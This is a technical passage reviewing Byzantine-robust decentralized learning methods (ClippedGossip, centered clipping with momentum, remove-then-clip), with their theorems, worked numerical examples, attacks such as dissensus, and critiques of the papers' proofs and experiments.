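Two examples show why the weight on Byzantine links matters more than the number of attackers. Suppose 20 honest nodes form a ring and one attacker has a link to all of them. If the attacker reports a low degree, it can get a weight of 1/4 at every node, although it is less than 5% of the network. Now suppose 100 attackers are connected to the honest nodes through a single link to one of them. The attackers outnumber the honest nodes five to one, but they can influence them only through that link, whose weight is at most 1/4. In both cases $\delta_{max}$ is at most 1/4. This measure is pessimistic when only one node is badly exposed, as in the second case, and He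 et al. expect that some weighted average over the nodes could replace it.

The effect of the Byzantine weight $\delta_{max}$ depends on how quickly honest information spreads, which is measured by the spectral gap $\gamma$. In each round, honest averaging removes at least a proportion $\gamma$ of the disagreement. Under ClippedGossip, the attackers can put back a proportion of up to $c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}$, where $c$ is a constant. The honest nodes make progress if $\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}$, or equivalently if $\delta_{max}/\gamma^2 < 1/c^2$. Halving the spectral gap therefore raises this ratio as much as quadrupling the attackers' weight.

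He et al. give $\gamma = 0.35$ and $\delta_{max} = 0.1$ as an example of a network that can be defended, where the ratio $\delta_{max}/\gamma^2$ is about 0.8. In the proof's dumbbell with ten nodes per clique, $\delta_{max}$ is about 0.09 but $\gamma$ is only about 0.015, so the ratio is around 400. With 20 nodes per clique, the ratio rises to about 2,500, even though the attacker's weight halves. Gaucher et al., who later derived a limit from a different measure of connectivity, also warn that conditions based on the spectral gap become orders of magnitude harder to meet on large, sparse graphs.

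To test the ratio $\delta_{max}/\gamma^2$, He and colleagues used a network of four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, with attackers beside the two middle nodes. They varied the link weights to change $\gamma$ and $\delta_{max}$ separately. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost in proportion to the ratio, which predicted the error better than either quantity alone. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors throughout. The experiment used one small network and one type of attack. Its largest $\gamma$ was only about 0.03, so the results support the ratio mainly for poorly connected networks.

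The ratio also shows why He and colleagues recommend adding random links to a network. Adding a second link to their dumbbell network raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This would cut the ratio by about 70% for the same Byzantine weight, provided that the nodes use a rule that lets honest models through.

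## ClippedGossip: limiting how far any neighbour can pull (2022–2023)

ClippedGossip clips distant models instead of discarding them, so honest models that are distant still contribute. An attacker can also always influence the result, but only up to a limit.

### From the server's last result to the node's own model

The idea comes from learning with a server. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced centered clipping, in which the server keeps a reference vector $v$, normally the combined update from the previous round. When the $n$ machines send their new updates $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the server computes

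$$v_{new} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\Big)$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of $v$ is used unchanged. A more distant update is moved straight toward $v$ until it is exactly $\tau$ away. If 10 of 100 machines are malicious, they can therefore shift the result by at most $\tau/10$.

One motivation was that rules that look for a middle value can fail even with IID data and no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues made MNIST unbalanced, so that each digit was half as common as the one before, and spread it over 16 machines that each used one image per batch. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Most gradients in a round came from those two digits, and the rules treated the others as outliers. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have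 this problem.

A decentralized network has no common result from the previous round to use as a reference. He and colleagues replace it with the node's own model, the only one that a node knows to be honest. This is why they first called the method self-centered clipping. Node $i$ computes

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\Big(x_i^t + \mathrm{Clip}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z, \tau) = \min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big)\, z$$

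During training, the models on the right are those that the nodes hold after their gradient steps.

The node leaves a neighbour's model unchanged if it lies within distance $\tau_i$ of its own, and otherwise moves it in a straight line towards its own model until it is $\tau_i$ away. The node then takes the usual weighted average. If it instead ignored the attackers and gave their weight to its own model, the result would differ by at most $\delta_i \tau_i$, plus any error from clipping honest models. The method takes little computation, since the node measures one distance per neighbour.

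The ball limits the total distance but does not limit each parameter separately, so an attacker can put the whole distance into one parameter, as in El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack on Krum. With a radius of 1 and a mixing weight of 1/6, the attacker can move that parameter by about 0.17 in one round. Trimming would remove the attacker's value for that parameter as an obvious outlier.

### The oracle radius

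The proofs use the radius

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

where the sum runs over node $i$'s honest neighbours and the squared distances are expected values. It is an oracle radius, because a node would need to know which neighbours are honest to compute it.

The formula balances two errors. The attackers can move the node by up to $\delta_i\tau_i$, so a smaller radius limits them more, but it also clips honest models. The proof bounds the error from clipping honest models by $S/\tau_i$, where $S$ is the weighted sum of squared distances in the formula. Setting $\tau_i = \sqrt{S/\delta_i}$ makes the two bounds equal and minimizes the sum of their squares.

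In the running example, the squared distances from node $i$ to its four honest neighbours are 0.0100, 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.0121, which sum to 0.025. The mixing weights and $\delta_i$ all equal 1/6 and cancel, so the radius is $\sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.158$. The farthest honest neighbour is 0.11 away, so the node clips no honest model.

ClippedGossip limits the damage attackers can do but does not detect them. When the crude attacker sends 9.0, the node clips this value to 0.658 and ends at 0.533, compared with 1.923 under plain averaging. The hidden attacker's 0.41 is only 0.09 from the node's own value, so the node does not clip it and ends at 0.492, the same as under plain averaging.

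With clipping, the node ends between 0.480 and 0.533 whatever the attacker sends, a range about as wide as the 0.4825 to 0.535 under trimming. But under the hidden attack, the node ends at 0.492 with clipping, closer to the honest average of 0.507 than the 0.485 it reached with trimming, because clipping does not increase the attacker's weight.

Under plain averaging in a fully linked network, the lazy attacker that kept sending 0.41 eventually pulled the honest nodes most of the way to that value. With the oracle radius, the honest nodes stop at 0.492 after one round. They now agree, so all the distances in the formula are 0, which makes the radius 0 and prevents the attacker from moving them further. In real training, each gradient step separates the models again, so the attacker can again move them somewhat.

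### What one round guarantees

He and colleagues prove a bound on a single round without gradient steps. Let $\rho^2$ be the consensus error before the round. With the oracle radius, the average squared distance of the honest models from their old mean is afterwards at most

$$\big(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}\big)^2 \rho^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. The mean itself also moves, by at most $c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}\,\rho$.

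Without attackers, $\delta_{max} = 0$ and the factor is $(1-\gamma)^2$, as in plain gossip averaging. For the three nodes in a line, $\gamma = 1/3$ and the factor is 4/9, which matches the earlier drop in consensus error from 6 to 2.67. If the honest nodes already agree, $\rho = 0$ and they don't move, as happened from the second round of the lazy attack. In a fully connected network with equal weights, $\gamma = 1$ and the factor is $c^2\delta_{max}$. Karimireddy and colleagues had used a bound of this form to define a robust rule for learning with a server.

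The factor is below 1 only if $\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}$, the condition for progress that underlies the ratio $\delta_{max}/\gamma^2$.

The bound on the mean matters because the nodes could agree on a wrong value. The mean can move in every round, but each movement is limited by a disagreement that keeps shrinking. Adding up all the rounds gives a total drift of at most

$$\frac{c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}}{\gamma - c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}}\,\rho$$

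where $\rho$ now refers to the start. For example, if $c\sqrt{\delta_{max}}$ is a fifth of $\gamma$, the mean drifts by at most a quarter of the initial disagreement.

The proof supports the relation between $\delta_{max}$ and $\gamma^2$, but the constant is large. With $c = \sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, the proof guarantees progress only when $\delta_{max} < \gamma^2/32$, so even in a fully connected network the attackers must hold less than about 3% of the weight. The proof does not cover He and colleagues' example of a network that can be defended, where $\delta_{max}$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.35. At that $\gamma$, it allows a $\delta_{max}$ of only about 0.004.

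### Why the nodes need momentum

A limit on each round is not enough against attacks like ALIE, whose small shifts all point the same way and add up. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every method without memory is vulnerable to such attacks. A method has no memory in this sense if its result would stay the same when the machines swapped names in each round. With enough machines, there is always a strongly convex problem on which such a method's expected loss remains above the minimum by an amount of order

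$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients, and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. More training does not remove this error.

The reason is that honest data can look like an attack. If a tenth of the gradients point in an unusual direction in every round, the senders could be attackers or honest machines that happened to draw unusual examples. The only way to tell is to track who sent the gradients, because the attackers are the same machines each time. Karimireddy and colleagues add that no method would converge if different machines could turn Byzantine in each round. In their tests, even centered clipping lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack when used without momentum.

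Their remedy is worker momentum, which He and colleagues adopt for ClippedGossip. Each honest node keeps a running average $m_i$ of its own gradients and uses it in place of the latest gradient:

$$m_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_i^t + \alpha\, g_i(x_i^t), \qquad x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \eta\, m_i^{t+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Their random errors partly cancel, and if the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 23% of that of a single gradient. A malicious update that was one standard deviation from the honest mean would now be more than four away. To stay hidden, the attacker must shrink its shift to about a quarter of its former size, which also reduces the damage it can build up over many rounds.

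This kind of memory avoids Guo and colleagues' objection to keeping records of neighbours' behaviour, because a node averages its own past gradients and does not build up trust in its neighbours. The node still clips an attacker's next message, however long the attacker has behaved well.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum with a server and 25 machines training a larger network on CIFAR-10. Five of the machines were Byzantine, or eleven in the IPM tests. Momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules. Centered clipping did best in almost every case, and under ALIE and IPM it was nearly as accurate as training without attackers.

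Momentum removes random errors but not differences in data. If one car's data contains only snow, its gradients differ from the others' in the same way in every round, so averaging them over time does not remove the difference. With non-IID data, an attacker can therefore still hide among honest models that differ from one another.

### What training guarantees

He and colleagues combine clipping and momentum in a theorem about training. It rests on four assumptions:

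- The honest subgraph is connected.
- The mixing weights are non-negative, each honest node's weights sum to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. Metropolis–Hastings weights satisfy this.
- At every possible model, the variance of each node's gradients is at most $\sigma^2$, and the heterogeneity is at most $\zeta^2$.
- The gradients do not change abruptly. Between two models, a node's expected gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

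The third assumption is strict because it must hold for every possible model. If two nodes have gradients $x$ and $2x$, the difference between them grows without limit as $x$ grows, so no finite $\zeta^2$ is large enough. The proof also assumes that all honest nodes start from the same model, use the oracle radius and communicate in synchronized rounds on a fixed network.

Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest nodes and $\bar{x}^t$ the mean of their models. If $\delta_{max}$ is at most of order $\gamma^2$ and the nodes train for long enough, then

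$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert\nabla f(\bar{x}^t)\rVert^2 \ \lesssim\ \frac{\delta_{max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2} + \varepsilon$$

where the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. More training makes $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, but the first term remains unless there are no attackers or all nodes have the same expected gradients. The honest models also approach one another, and their consensus error is of order $\zeta^2/(\gamma^2 T)$.

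This theorem covers cases that BRIDGE's does not. It allows non-IID data and a nonconvex loss, and it does not require training to start near a good solution. However, it guarantees only a small gradient, which a poor model can also have.

The theorem also describes how quickly training proceeds. In a fully connected network, the main term in the number of rounds grows as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \delta_{max}\Big)$$

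More nodes reduce the effect of gradient noise only until $1/n$ is small compared with $\delta_{max}$. If the attackers hold 1% of the weight, adding nodes beyond 100 can at most halve the noise term.

The constants are again too large for networks of realistic size. The proof requires $\delta_{max} \le \gamma^2/10{,}240$, so a fully connected network with equal weights would need more than 10,000 nodes to tolerate one attacker. At the largest attacker weight allowed, the remaining error could be about $3\zeta^2$, which may be no better than training alone. In the earlier example with gradients $x-1$ and $x+1$, a node that trains alone ends where its own gradient is 0 and the average gradient is 1 or −1, so the squared average gradient is 1, which equals $\zeta^2$. He and colleagues criticize earlier methods for offering no evidence that they beat training alone, but with these constants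 they can prove that their own method does so only when the attackers have even less weight. They note that a more careful proof would give better constants.

### Tests under four attacks

He et al. tested ClippedGossip with non-IID MNIST data on two networks. One was a small-world network of ten honest nodes, each linked to its two nearest neighbours, with a 15% chance of rewiring each link to a random node. The other was a torus, a three-by-three grid of honest nodes with opposite edges joined. In both, two attackers had links to two randomly chosen honest nodes. The reported spectral gaps were 0.084 for the small-world network and 0.131 for the torus.

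The attackers used ALIE, IPM, bit-flipping or label-flipping. In label-flipping, an attacker trains its model on wrong labels. For ALIE, the attackers tailored their message to the honest models around each target.

ClippedGossip did best on both networks under all four attacks, and the geometric median came second. The rules generally did better on the torus than on the small-world network. The geometric median does not do this well on every network, since it had kept the two cliques of the dumbbell apart even without attackers, so He and colleagues recommend ClippedGossip for networks with limited connections.

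An attacker in these tests can have a weight of 1/4 at a node with three neighbours, far above the roughly 0.0002 that the one-round theorem allows on the small-world network. The results are therefore encouraging for practice but do not test the theorem.

By default, He and colleagues ran each MNIST test only once, which leaves some uncertainty in these results. They also fixed the radius at 1, so the results provide little evidence about the oracle radius. The paper's description of the torus is inconsistent because it gives each of the nine honest nodes three honest neighbours, which would require an odd number of link ends. A real three-by-three torus gives each node four neighbours, and its spectral gap would be at least 0.4 here. These problems weaken the comparison between the two networks as evidence for the role of connectivity.

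Another experiment tested whether a node needs an honest majority around it. Five honest nodes with IID data formed a ring, and each also had two Byzantine neighbours. In this setup, the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. When one node had a third Byzantine neighbour, both rules always failed, while ClippedGossip still worked.

The radius in this test was only 0.1, which keeps a node close to its own model. That may be enough with IID data, because a node that ignored its neighbours would also learn. The test shows that ClippedGossip can protect an outnumbered node from its neighbours, but not that the node gained anything from them.

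### Dissensus: turning disagreement against the network

He and colleagues also designed an attack for networks without a server. Their dissensus attack, which IPM partly inspired, pushes each honest node away from its honest neighbours. A Byzantine neighbour $j$ of node $i$ sends

$$x_j = x_i - \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\delta_i}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} w_{ik}(x_k - x_i)$$

The sum is the total pull of node $i$'s honest neighbours, and $\varepsilon_i$ sets the strength of the attack. At $\varepsilon_i = 1$, the attackers cancel this pull exactly, so under plain averaging the node does not move, as in Wu and colleagues' isolation attack. At higher values, the node moves away from its honest neighbours.

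In the running example, the honest neighbours' differences from node $i$ are −0.10, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, which add up to 0.04. If the attacker sends 0.46, the average is 0.50, where the node started. At $\varepsilon_i = 1.5$, the attacker sends 0.44 and the node moves to 0.497. Both messages are well within the oracle radius of 0.158, so ClippedGossip doesn't clip them in this round.

In zero-sum, an older attack by Peng and Ling, the attacker tries to make the models around a node add up to zero. In the example, the attacker would send −2.04, which clipping would pull back to 0.342. Dissensus is harder to counter because its messages can stay close to the target's own model.

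The attacker must know every honest model around each target. He et al. also claim that the attack has no effect in a fully connected network, because all the pushes cancel. This can be true only of the honest nodes' mean. The pushes add up to zero over all honest nodes, but each node receives only the pushes aimed at it. Under plain averaging with $\varepsilon_i = 1$, every node keeps its own model in any network, including a fully connected one, and the nodes never agree.

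Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, derive the dissensus attack differently, as the small push that most increases the squared differences between linked honest nodes in the next round. If the attackers plan several rounds ahead, a better push is one that increases the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly, such as the difference between the two cliques of a dumbbell. Gaucher and colleagues call this the spectral heterogeneity attack.

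He and colleagues tested how ClippedGossip performs as the attackers' weight increases by running the dissensus attack with $\varepsilon_i = 1.5$ on a variant of the dumbbell with 11 honest nodes and up to three attackers. They adjusted the weights so that $\delta_{max}$ could rise to 0.5 while $\gamma$ and the heterogeneity stayed the same.

Accuracy dropped significantly as $\delta_{max}$ grew. When $\delta_{max}$ was large, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either clique, because the cliques had stopped influencing each other and settled on different models. He and colleagues conjecture that attackers who block the link between two groups do not ruin training altogether, and that the models within each group still agree.

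This fits a theorem whose error bound grows with $\delta_{max}$, but it does not show that the error grows in proportion to $\delta_{max}$ or that no better rule could avoid the error. In a related test with the two attackers away from the link between the cliques, ClippedGossip was the only robust rule tested that brought the cliques to agreement on non-IID data.

### Choosing a radius without the oracle

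The main objection to ClippedGossip, raised by Gaucher and colleagues, is that a node must know which neighbours are honest to compute the clipping radius for which the method is proven to work. A node that knew this would not need the defence, because it could average with only its honest neighbours. The formula also uses expected distances, so the node must know how noisy its neighbours' updates are.

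He and colleagues offer an adaptive radius for practical use. Node $i$ sorts its neighbours by distance and selects the closest ones, up to a total weight of $1-\delta_{max}$. With $S_i$ as the selected set, the radius is

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in S_i} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

The node still needs an estimate of the attackers' weight, but it doesn't need to know who they are. In the running example, it must count its own weight towards the limit of 5/6. Otherwise all five neighbours would qualify, and the crude attacker's 9.0 would raise the radius to 3.47. If the node counts itself, it selects the four closest neighbours:

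| | Oracle radius | Result | Adaptive radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attack (9.0) | 0.158 | 0.533 | 0.065 | 0.516 |
| Hidden attack (0.41) | 0.158 | 0.492 | 0.059 | 0.495 |

The adaptive radius comes closer to the honest average of 0.507 in both cases. It also clips the honest 0.40 and 0.61, but these lie on opposite sides of the node, so the errors largely cancel. On non-IID data, where the honest models that matter most may all lie on one side, a small radius would slow the spread of information, and with a radius of 0 the node would train alone.

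The adaptive radius can be much smaller than the oracle radius, although He and colleagues describe it as slightly smaller. Its formula omits the division by $\delta_i$. If the selected neighbours are exactly the honest ones, the adaptive radius is $\sqrt{\delta_i}$ times the oracle radius, which is 41% in the example and 10% when the attackers hold 1% of the weight. The theorems do not cover the adaptive radius.

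Lie He and colleagues support the adaptive clipping radius with a test on a dumbbell network whose cliques each had five honest nodes and one attacker. The adaptive radius did well under bit-flipping, label-flipping and ALIE attacks. Fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 also gave similar accuracy, so they conclude that accuracy is not very sensitive to the radius.

Gaucher and colleagues disagree and call the radius a very sensitive parameter. They say the effects of a wrong choice are unclear, especially those of under-clipping, where the radius is too large and messages are clipped too little. The disagreement may come from the different attacks tested. ALIE stays close to the honest models whatever the radius is, so a larger radius lets it do little extra damage. Gaucher and colleagues instead tested attackers whose messages were far enough away to use the full radius every time. Against these attackers,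 doubling the radius doubles the damage each message can do.

Wu and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the clipping radius can be too large in practice. On non-IID data, ClippedGossip did exactly as badly as plain averaging under sign-flipping attacks, probably because the radius was so large that the nodes hardly clipped anything.

Gaucher and colleagues tested a version of the adaptive rule on a fully connected network of 20 nodes. The honest nodes held random vectors with five entries and averaged them for 30 rounds, without training. With one attacker, the adaptive rule matched their own local clipping rule, which a node can compute and which comes with a proof. With more attackers, it did worse than their rule against the most damaging attack. It did better when the Byzantine nodes caused no disturbance, which they take as a sign that the adaptive rule clips too little.

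This comparison is somewhat unfair to He and colleagues. In the tested version, a node with $b$ Byzantine neighbours sets its radius to the distance of its $(b+1)$-th farthest neighbour. The original formula takes a kind of average over the selected neighbours and never gives a larger radius when the weights are equal. Under the crude attack in the running example, the tested version would use a radius of 0.11 and the original 0.065, so the original rule clips more than the results suggest.

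In the same tests, on the fully connected network, the spectral attack did much more damage to clipping than dissensus did, and so did a simple attack in which all Byzantine nodes push in one fixed direction. On a sparser network, a torus with an extra honest node linked to all the others and two Byzantine neighbours per honest node, only the spectral attack disrupted the adaptive rule. The tests in the ClippedGossip paper included neither the spectral attack nor the fixed-direction attack.

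## Removing distant neighbours before averaging: remove-then-clip and BALANCE (2024)

Under ClippedGossip, a message far from a node's own model still moves the node by the full clipping radius times the sender's weight. Two defences from 2024 discard such messages instead. In remove-then-clip (RTC), a node drops its farthest neighbours up to a fixed total weight. In BALANCE, it drops all neighbours beyond a fixed tolerance, however many there are.

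### Remove-then-clip, step by step

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, wanted a guarantee like ClippedGossip's without the oracle radius, which a node can compute only if it knows which neighbours are honest. Under RTC, a node needs only an upper bound on $\delta_{max}$, the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node. The nodes take a gradient step with momentum and exchange models, as in ClippedGossip. Node $i$ then does the following:

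1. It measures the distance from its own model to each neighbour's.
2. It removes the farthest neighbours one by one, and stops before their total weight would exceed $\delta_{max}$.
3. It gives the weight of the removed neighbours to its own model.
4. It computes a clipping radius $\tau_i$ from the surviving set $S_i$.
5. It pulls any survivor that is farther away than $\tau_i$ back to that distance.
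6. It takes the weighted average.

The radius and the result are

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_{max}}\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}, \qquad x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in S_i} w_{ij}\big(x_i + \mathrm{Clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\big) + \sum_{j\ \text{removed}} w_{ij}\, x_i$$

This is the oracle radius with the survivors in place of the honest neighbours and $\delta_{max}$ in place of $\delta_i$. It also equals He and colleagues' adaptive radius divided by $\sqrt{\delta_{max}}$. RTC therefore clips less than the adaptive rule, but it also discards the farthest models entirely. The paper uses expected squared distances, which a node cannot observe, so a node would have to use the distances it measures.

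Anyone who implements RTC from the paper should know of two slips. The pseudocode searches for the farthest neighbour among all neighbours each time, including those already removed, so it would keep selecting the same one. The clipping formula also divides by the squared length of the difference:

$$\mathrm{Clip}(z, \tau) = z\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\Big)$$

With a radius of 2, this formula would move a model that is 4 away to a distance of 0.5 instead of 2. It would also pull in a model that is 1.5 away, which is within the radius and should stay where it is. The paper's text describes a projection onto a sphere around the node's own model, which requires the unsquared length, as in the formula of He and colleagues. The square is almost certainly a misprint, but the paper does not specify which formula the experiments used.

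### What happens when the attacker is not the farthest

In the running example, every weight is 1/6. With $\delta_{max} = 1/6$, node $i$ therefore removes exactly one neighbour.

| Attack | Removed value | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude (9.0) | 9.0 (the attacker) | 0.158 | 0.507 |
| Hidden (0.41) | 0.61 (honest) | 0.145 | 0.473 |

Against the crude attacker, a node running RTC removes the attacker's value of 9.0, keeps all four honest neighbours and ends at 0.507, the same value it would reach if the attacker's identity were known. ClippedGossip ended at 0.533 because it clipped the attacker's message but still counted it.

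Against the hidden attacker, RTC does worse than plain averaging. The attacker's value of 0.41 is 0.09 from the node's own 0.50, while the honest neighbour's 0.61 is 0.11 away, so the node removes the honest neighbour. It loses the 0.018 increase that 0.61 would have contributed and keeps the attacker's value, which lowers the result by 0.015. The node ends at 0.473, while plain averaging and ClippedGossip both ended at 0.492.

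Whatever the attacker sends, the node ends between 0.470 and 0.507. That range is narrower than ClippedGossip's 0.480 to 0.533, but its lower end is farther from the honest average. The node also removes weight when nobody attacks. If the fifth neighbour did not exist and node $i$ kept that neighbour's weight for itself, the node would still discard the value 0.61 and end at 0.488.

A lazy attacker, who sends 0.41 in every round, does limited damage. If the six nodes are all linked and take no gradient steps, some honest nodes remove the attacker in the second round and all do from the third round on, because by then their values are close together and 0.41 is the farthest away. The honest nodes settle at about 0.485, compared with 0.492 under ClippedGossip with the oracle radius.

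### Why the bound depends on the farthest honest neighbour

Yang and Ghaderi compare RTC's result $\hat{x}_i$ with the honest average $\bar{x}_i$, in which the Byzantine neighbours' weight goes to the node itself. Their lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - \bar{x}_i\rVert^2 \le 10\,\delta_{max}\,\max_{j\ \text{honest}}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where the maximum runs over node $i$'s honest neighbours. For ClippedGossip with the oracle radius, they give the bound

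$$4\,\delta_i \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

The RTC bound contains the largest squared distance to an honest neighbour, while the ClippedGossip bound contains a weighted sum of these squared distances, which is never larger. In the example, the largest squared distance is 0.0121 and the weighted sum is about 0.0042. The square roots of the full bounds limit the error to 0.142 for RTC and 0.053 for ClippedGossip.

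Yang and Ghaderi attribute the difference to ClippedGossip's use of a radius that no node can compute. The hidden attack suggests a more direct reason, which is that RTC always removes the farthest neighbours. An attacker who stays slightly closer than the farthest honest neighbour makes the node remove that neighbour, and the resulting error grows with that neighbour's distance.

Let $D$ be the distance to the farthest honest neighbour. If the attackers' weight is at most $\delta_{max}$, no remaining neighbour can be farther away than $D$, because the node would have removed it before reaching the farthest honest one. The remaining attackers can therefore move the node by at most $\delta_{max}D$, and the loss of honest neighbours can move it by at most another $\delta_{max}D$, for a total of $2\delta_{max}D$, or 0.037 in the example. An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this limit by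 sending a value just above 0.39.

This calculation uses only the removal step. Its squared limit is $4\delta_{max}^2D^2$, which is smaller than the lemma's $10\,\delta_{max}D^2$, but it does not replace the lemma because it applies to one fixed set of models, not to expected values. When all weights are equal and the node removes one neighbour, clipping has no effect, because the squared radius equals the sum of the survivors' squared distances and so no survivor can lie outside the radius. Clipping can matter only when the node removes at least two neighbours and one survivor is much farther away than the others.

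### The convergence theorem

Yang and Ghaderi state a theorem for training as a whole, with much the same conditions as ClippedGossip's. The honest subgraph must be connected, the honest nodes' gradients must not change abruptly, their noise and heterogeneity must be bounded, and $\delta_{max}$ must be at most of order $\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the spectral gap. The theorem also requires that the mixing weights of the whole network, including attackers, form a symmetric, doubly stochastic matrix, that the heterogeneity bound $\zeta^2$ hold for each node individually, and that the set of Byzantine nodes not change during training.

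The loss may be nonconvex and the data non-IID. After enough rounds, the squared gradient of the average loss, averaged over training, is then at most of order

$$\frac{\delta_{max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

plus terms that vanish as training continues. ClippedGossip's theorem leaves the same remainder. In a fully connected network, where $\gamma = 1$, it matches the order of a lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for distributed learning, so no rule could improve on it there except by a constant factor.

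Surprisingly, the weaker lemma leads to an equally strong theorem. Suppose ten honest nodes are all linked with equal weights, and nine hold 0 while one holds 1. The consensus error is 0.09. The squared distance from each node to its farthest honest neighbour, which RTC's bound uses, is 1, about 11 times the consensus error. The weighted sum in ClippedGossip's bound averages 0.18 over the nodes, only twice the consensus error. With more honest nodes, RTC's factor grows while ClippedGossip's stays at two.

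Wu and colleagues also measured error against the farthest honest model, and their condition for agreement becomes stricter with the square root of the number of honest nodes. Yang and Ghaderi's condition does not have this factor, and the conference paper states the theorem without a proof. The lemma alone does not explain the theorem, but the theorem may still be correct, since a proof could use more than the lemma.

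The condition on $\delta_{max}$ also excludes networks on which RTC would fail. In the dumbbell of two ten-node cliques, the single link has a weight of 1/11. A node at one end that allows for one attacker of that weight removes the farthest model it receives. When the cliques disagree, that is the only model from the other clique, so RTC prevents the cliques from agreeing, as trimming did. The theorem does not apply here because $\gamma^2$ is only about 0.0002. A node that doesn't know the whole network cannot check the condition.

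### Tests on random networks

Yang and Ghaderi tested RTC on networks of 30 nodes in which each pair had a link with probability 0.5. Either five nodes were Byzantine, with $\delta_{max} = 0.2$, or ten were, with $\delta_{max} = 0.3$. To make the data non-IID, they sorted the MNIST training images by digit and cut them into equal pieces, so each node had images of only one or two digits. They trained a linear classifier and a six-layer neural network.

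They compared RTC with UBAR, ClippedGossip and RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. The attackers used IPM, ALIE or dissensus, which pushes each node away from its honest neighbours. The table shows RTC's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, over ClippedGossip before the slash and over RFA after it.

| Model and number of attackers | IPM | ALIE | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 5 attackers | 10 / 14 | 6 / 3 | 9 / 6 |
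| Neural network, 5 attackers | 10 / 10 | 5 / 7 | 13 / 14 |
| Neural network, 10 attackers | 26 / 22 | 4 / 7 | 35 / 26 |

RTC performed best in every case and UBAR performed worst. With the linear classifier, RTC came relatively close to an ideal rule that averages only with honest neighbours. UBAR stayed below 40% accuracy with that classifier, as expected, since its loss test relies on IID data.

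With twice as many attackers, RTC's lead over ClippedGossip more than doubled under IPM and dissensus, but it did not grow under ALIE, whose messages stay close to the honest models. This fits the running example, since removing the farthest neighbours helps most when the attackers are among them. How far the IPM and dissensus messages were from the honest models depends on a strength setting that the paper does not report.

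Yang and Ghaderi also do not state which radius they used for ClippedGossip. Part of RTC's lead could come from an overly large radius, which makes ClippedGossip behave like plain averaging. The comparison also omits IOS, the existing rule closest to RTC's removal step. Yang and Ghaderi left out the trimmed mean too, arguing that it usually does worse than RFA, although it beat the geometric median under some attacks in Wu and colleagues' tests.

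They also did not test removal without clipping. On a 30-node network of this kind, the best-connected node typically has about 20 neighbours, so each link has a weight of about 0.05. With $\delta_{max} = 0.2$, a node removes about four neighbours and keeps about ten. It then clips a remaining neighbour only if that neighbour's squared distance is more than roughly 2.4 times the average among those it kept. Clipping may be rare once the four farthest neighbours are gone, in which case most of the benefit came from removal.

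Yang and Ghaderi tested RTC only on MNIST and one family of random graphs, which leaves harder cases open. In these graphs, each node has about 14 neighbours and no single link is essential, so if a node removes an honest neighbour by mistake, the same information can reach it through others. On a ring, each node has only two neighbours, with a weight of 1/3 each, and a node that allows for one attacker discards half of what it receives. The experiments did not include rings, grids or clustered networks, where ClippedGossip has its clearest advantage over rules that discard models. MNIST is also an easy task, and larger models trained on harder data may differ from one another in ways that make the farthest neighbour less likely to be an attacker.

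### Raising δ_max until the model is good enough

RTC requires knowing how much weight the attackers hold, but not who they are. To find this weight, Yang and Ghaderi suggest that the nodes start with a small $\delta_{max}$ and train for a number of rounds. If training does not converge or accuracy is below the desired level, the nodes raise $\delta_{max}$ and try again.

This needs a reliable measure of accuracy. A node that holds only images of the digit 3 cannot use its own data to test whether its model recognizes a 7. It would need a test set that covers all ten digits, and someone would have to supply that set to every node without letting an attacker change it. If the nodes reported their accuracies to one another, the Byzantine nodes could report false values.

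Poor accuracy also has more than one cause. The nodes may be removing too little weight and letting attackers through, or removing too much and always excluding rare but honest models. In the second case, raising $\delta_{max}$ makes the problem worse. Good accuracy is not conclusive either, because an attacker can behave well until the nodes have settled on a low value and then attack. A backdoor would barely change ordinary accuracy, even from the start.

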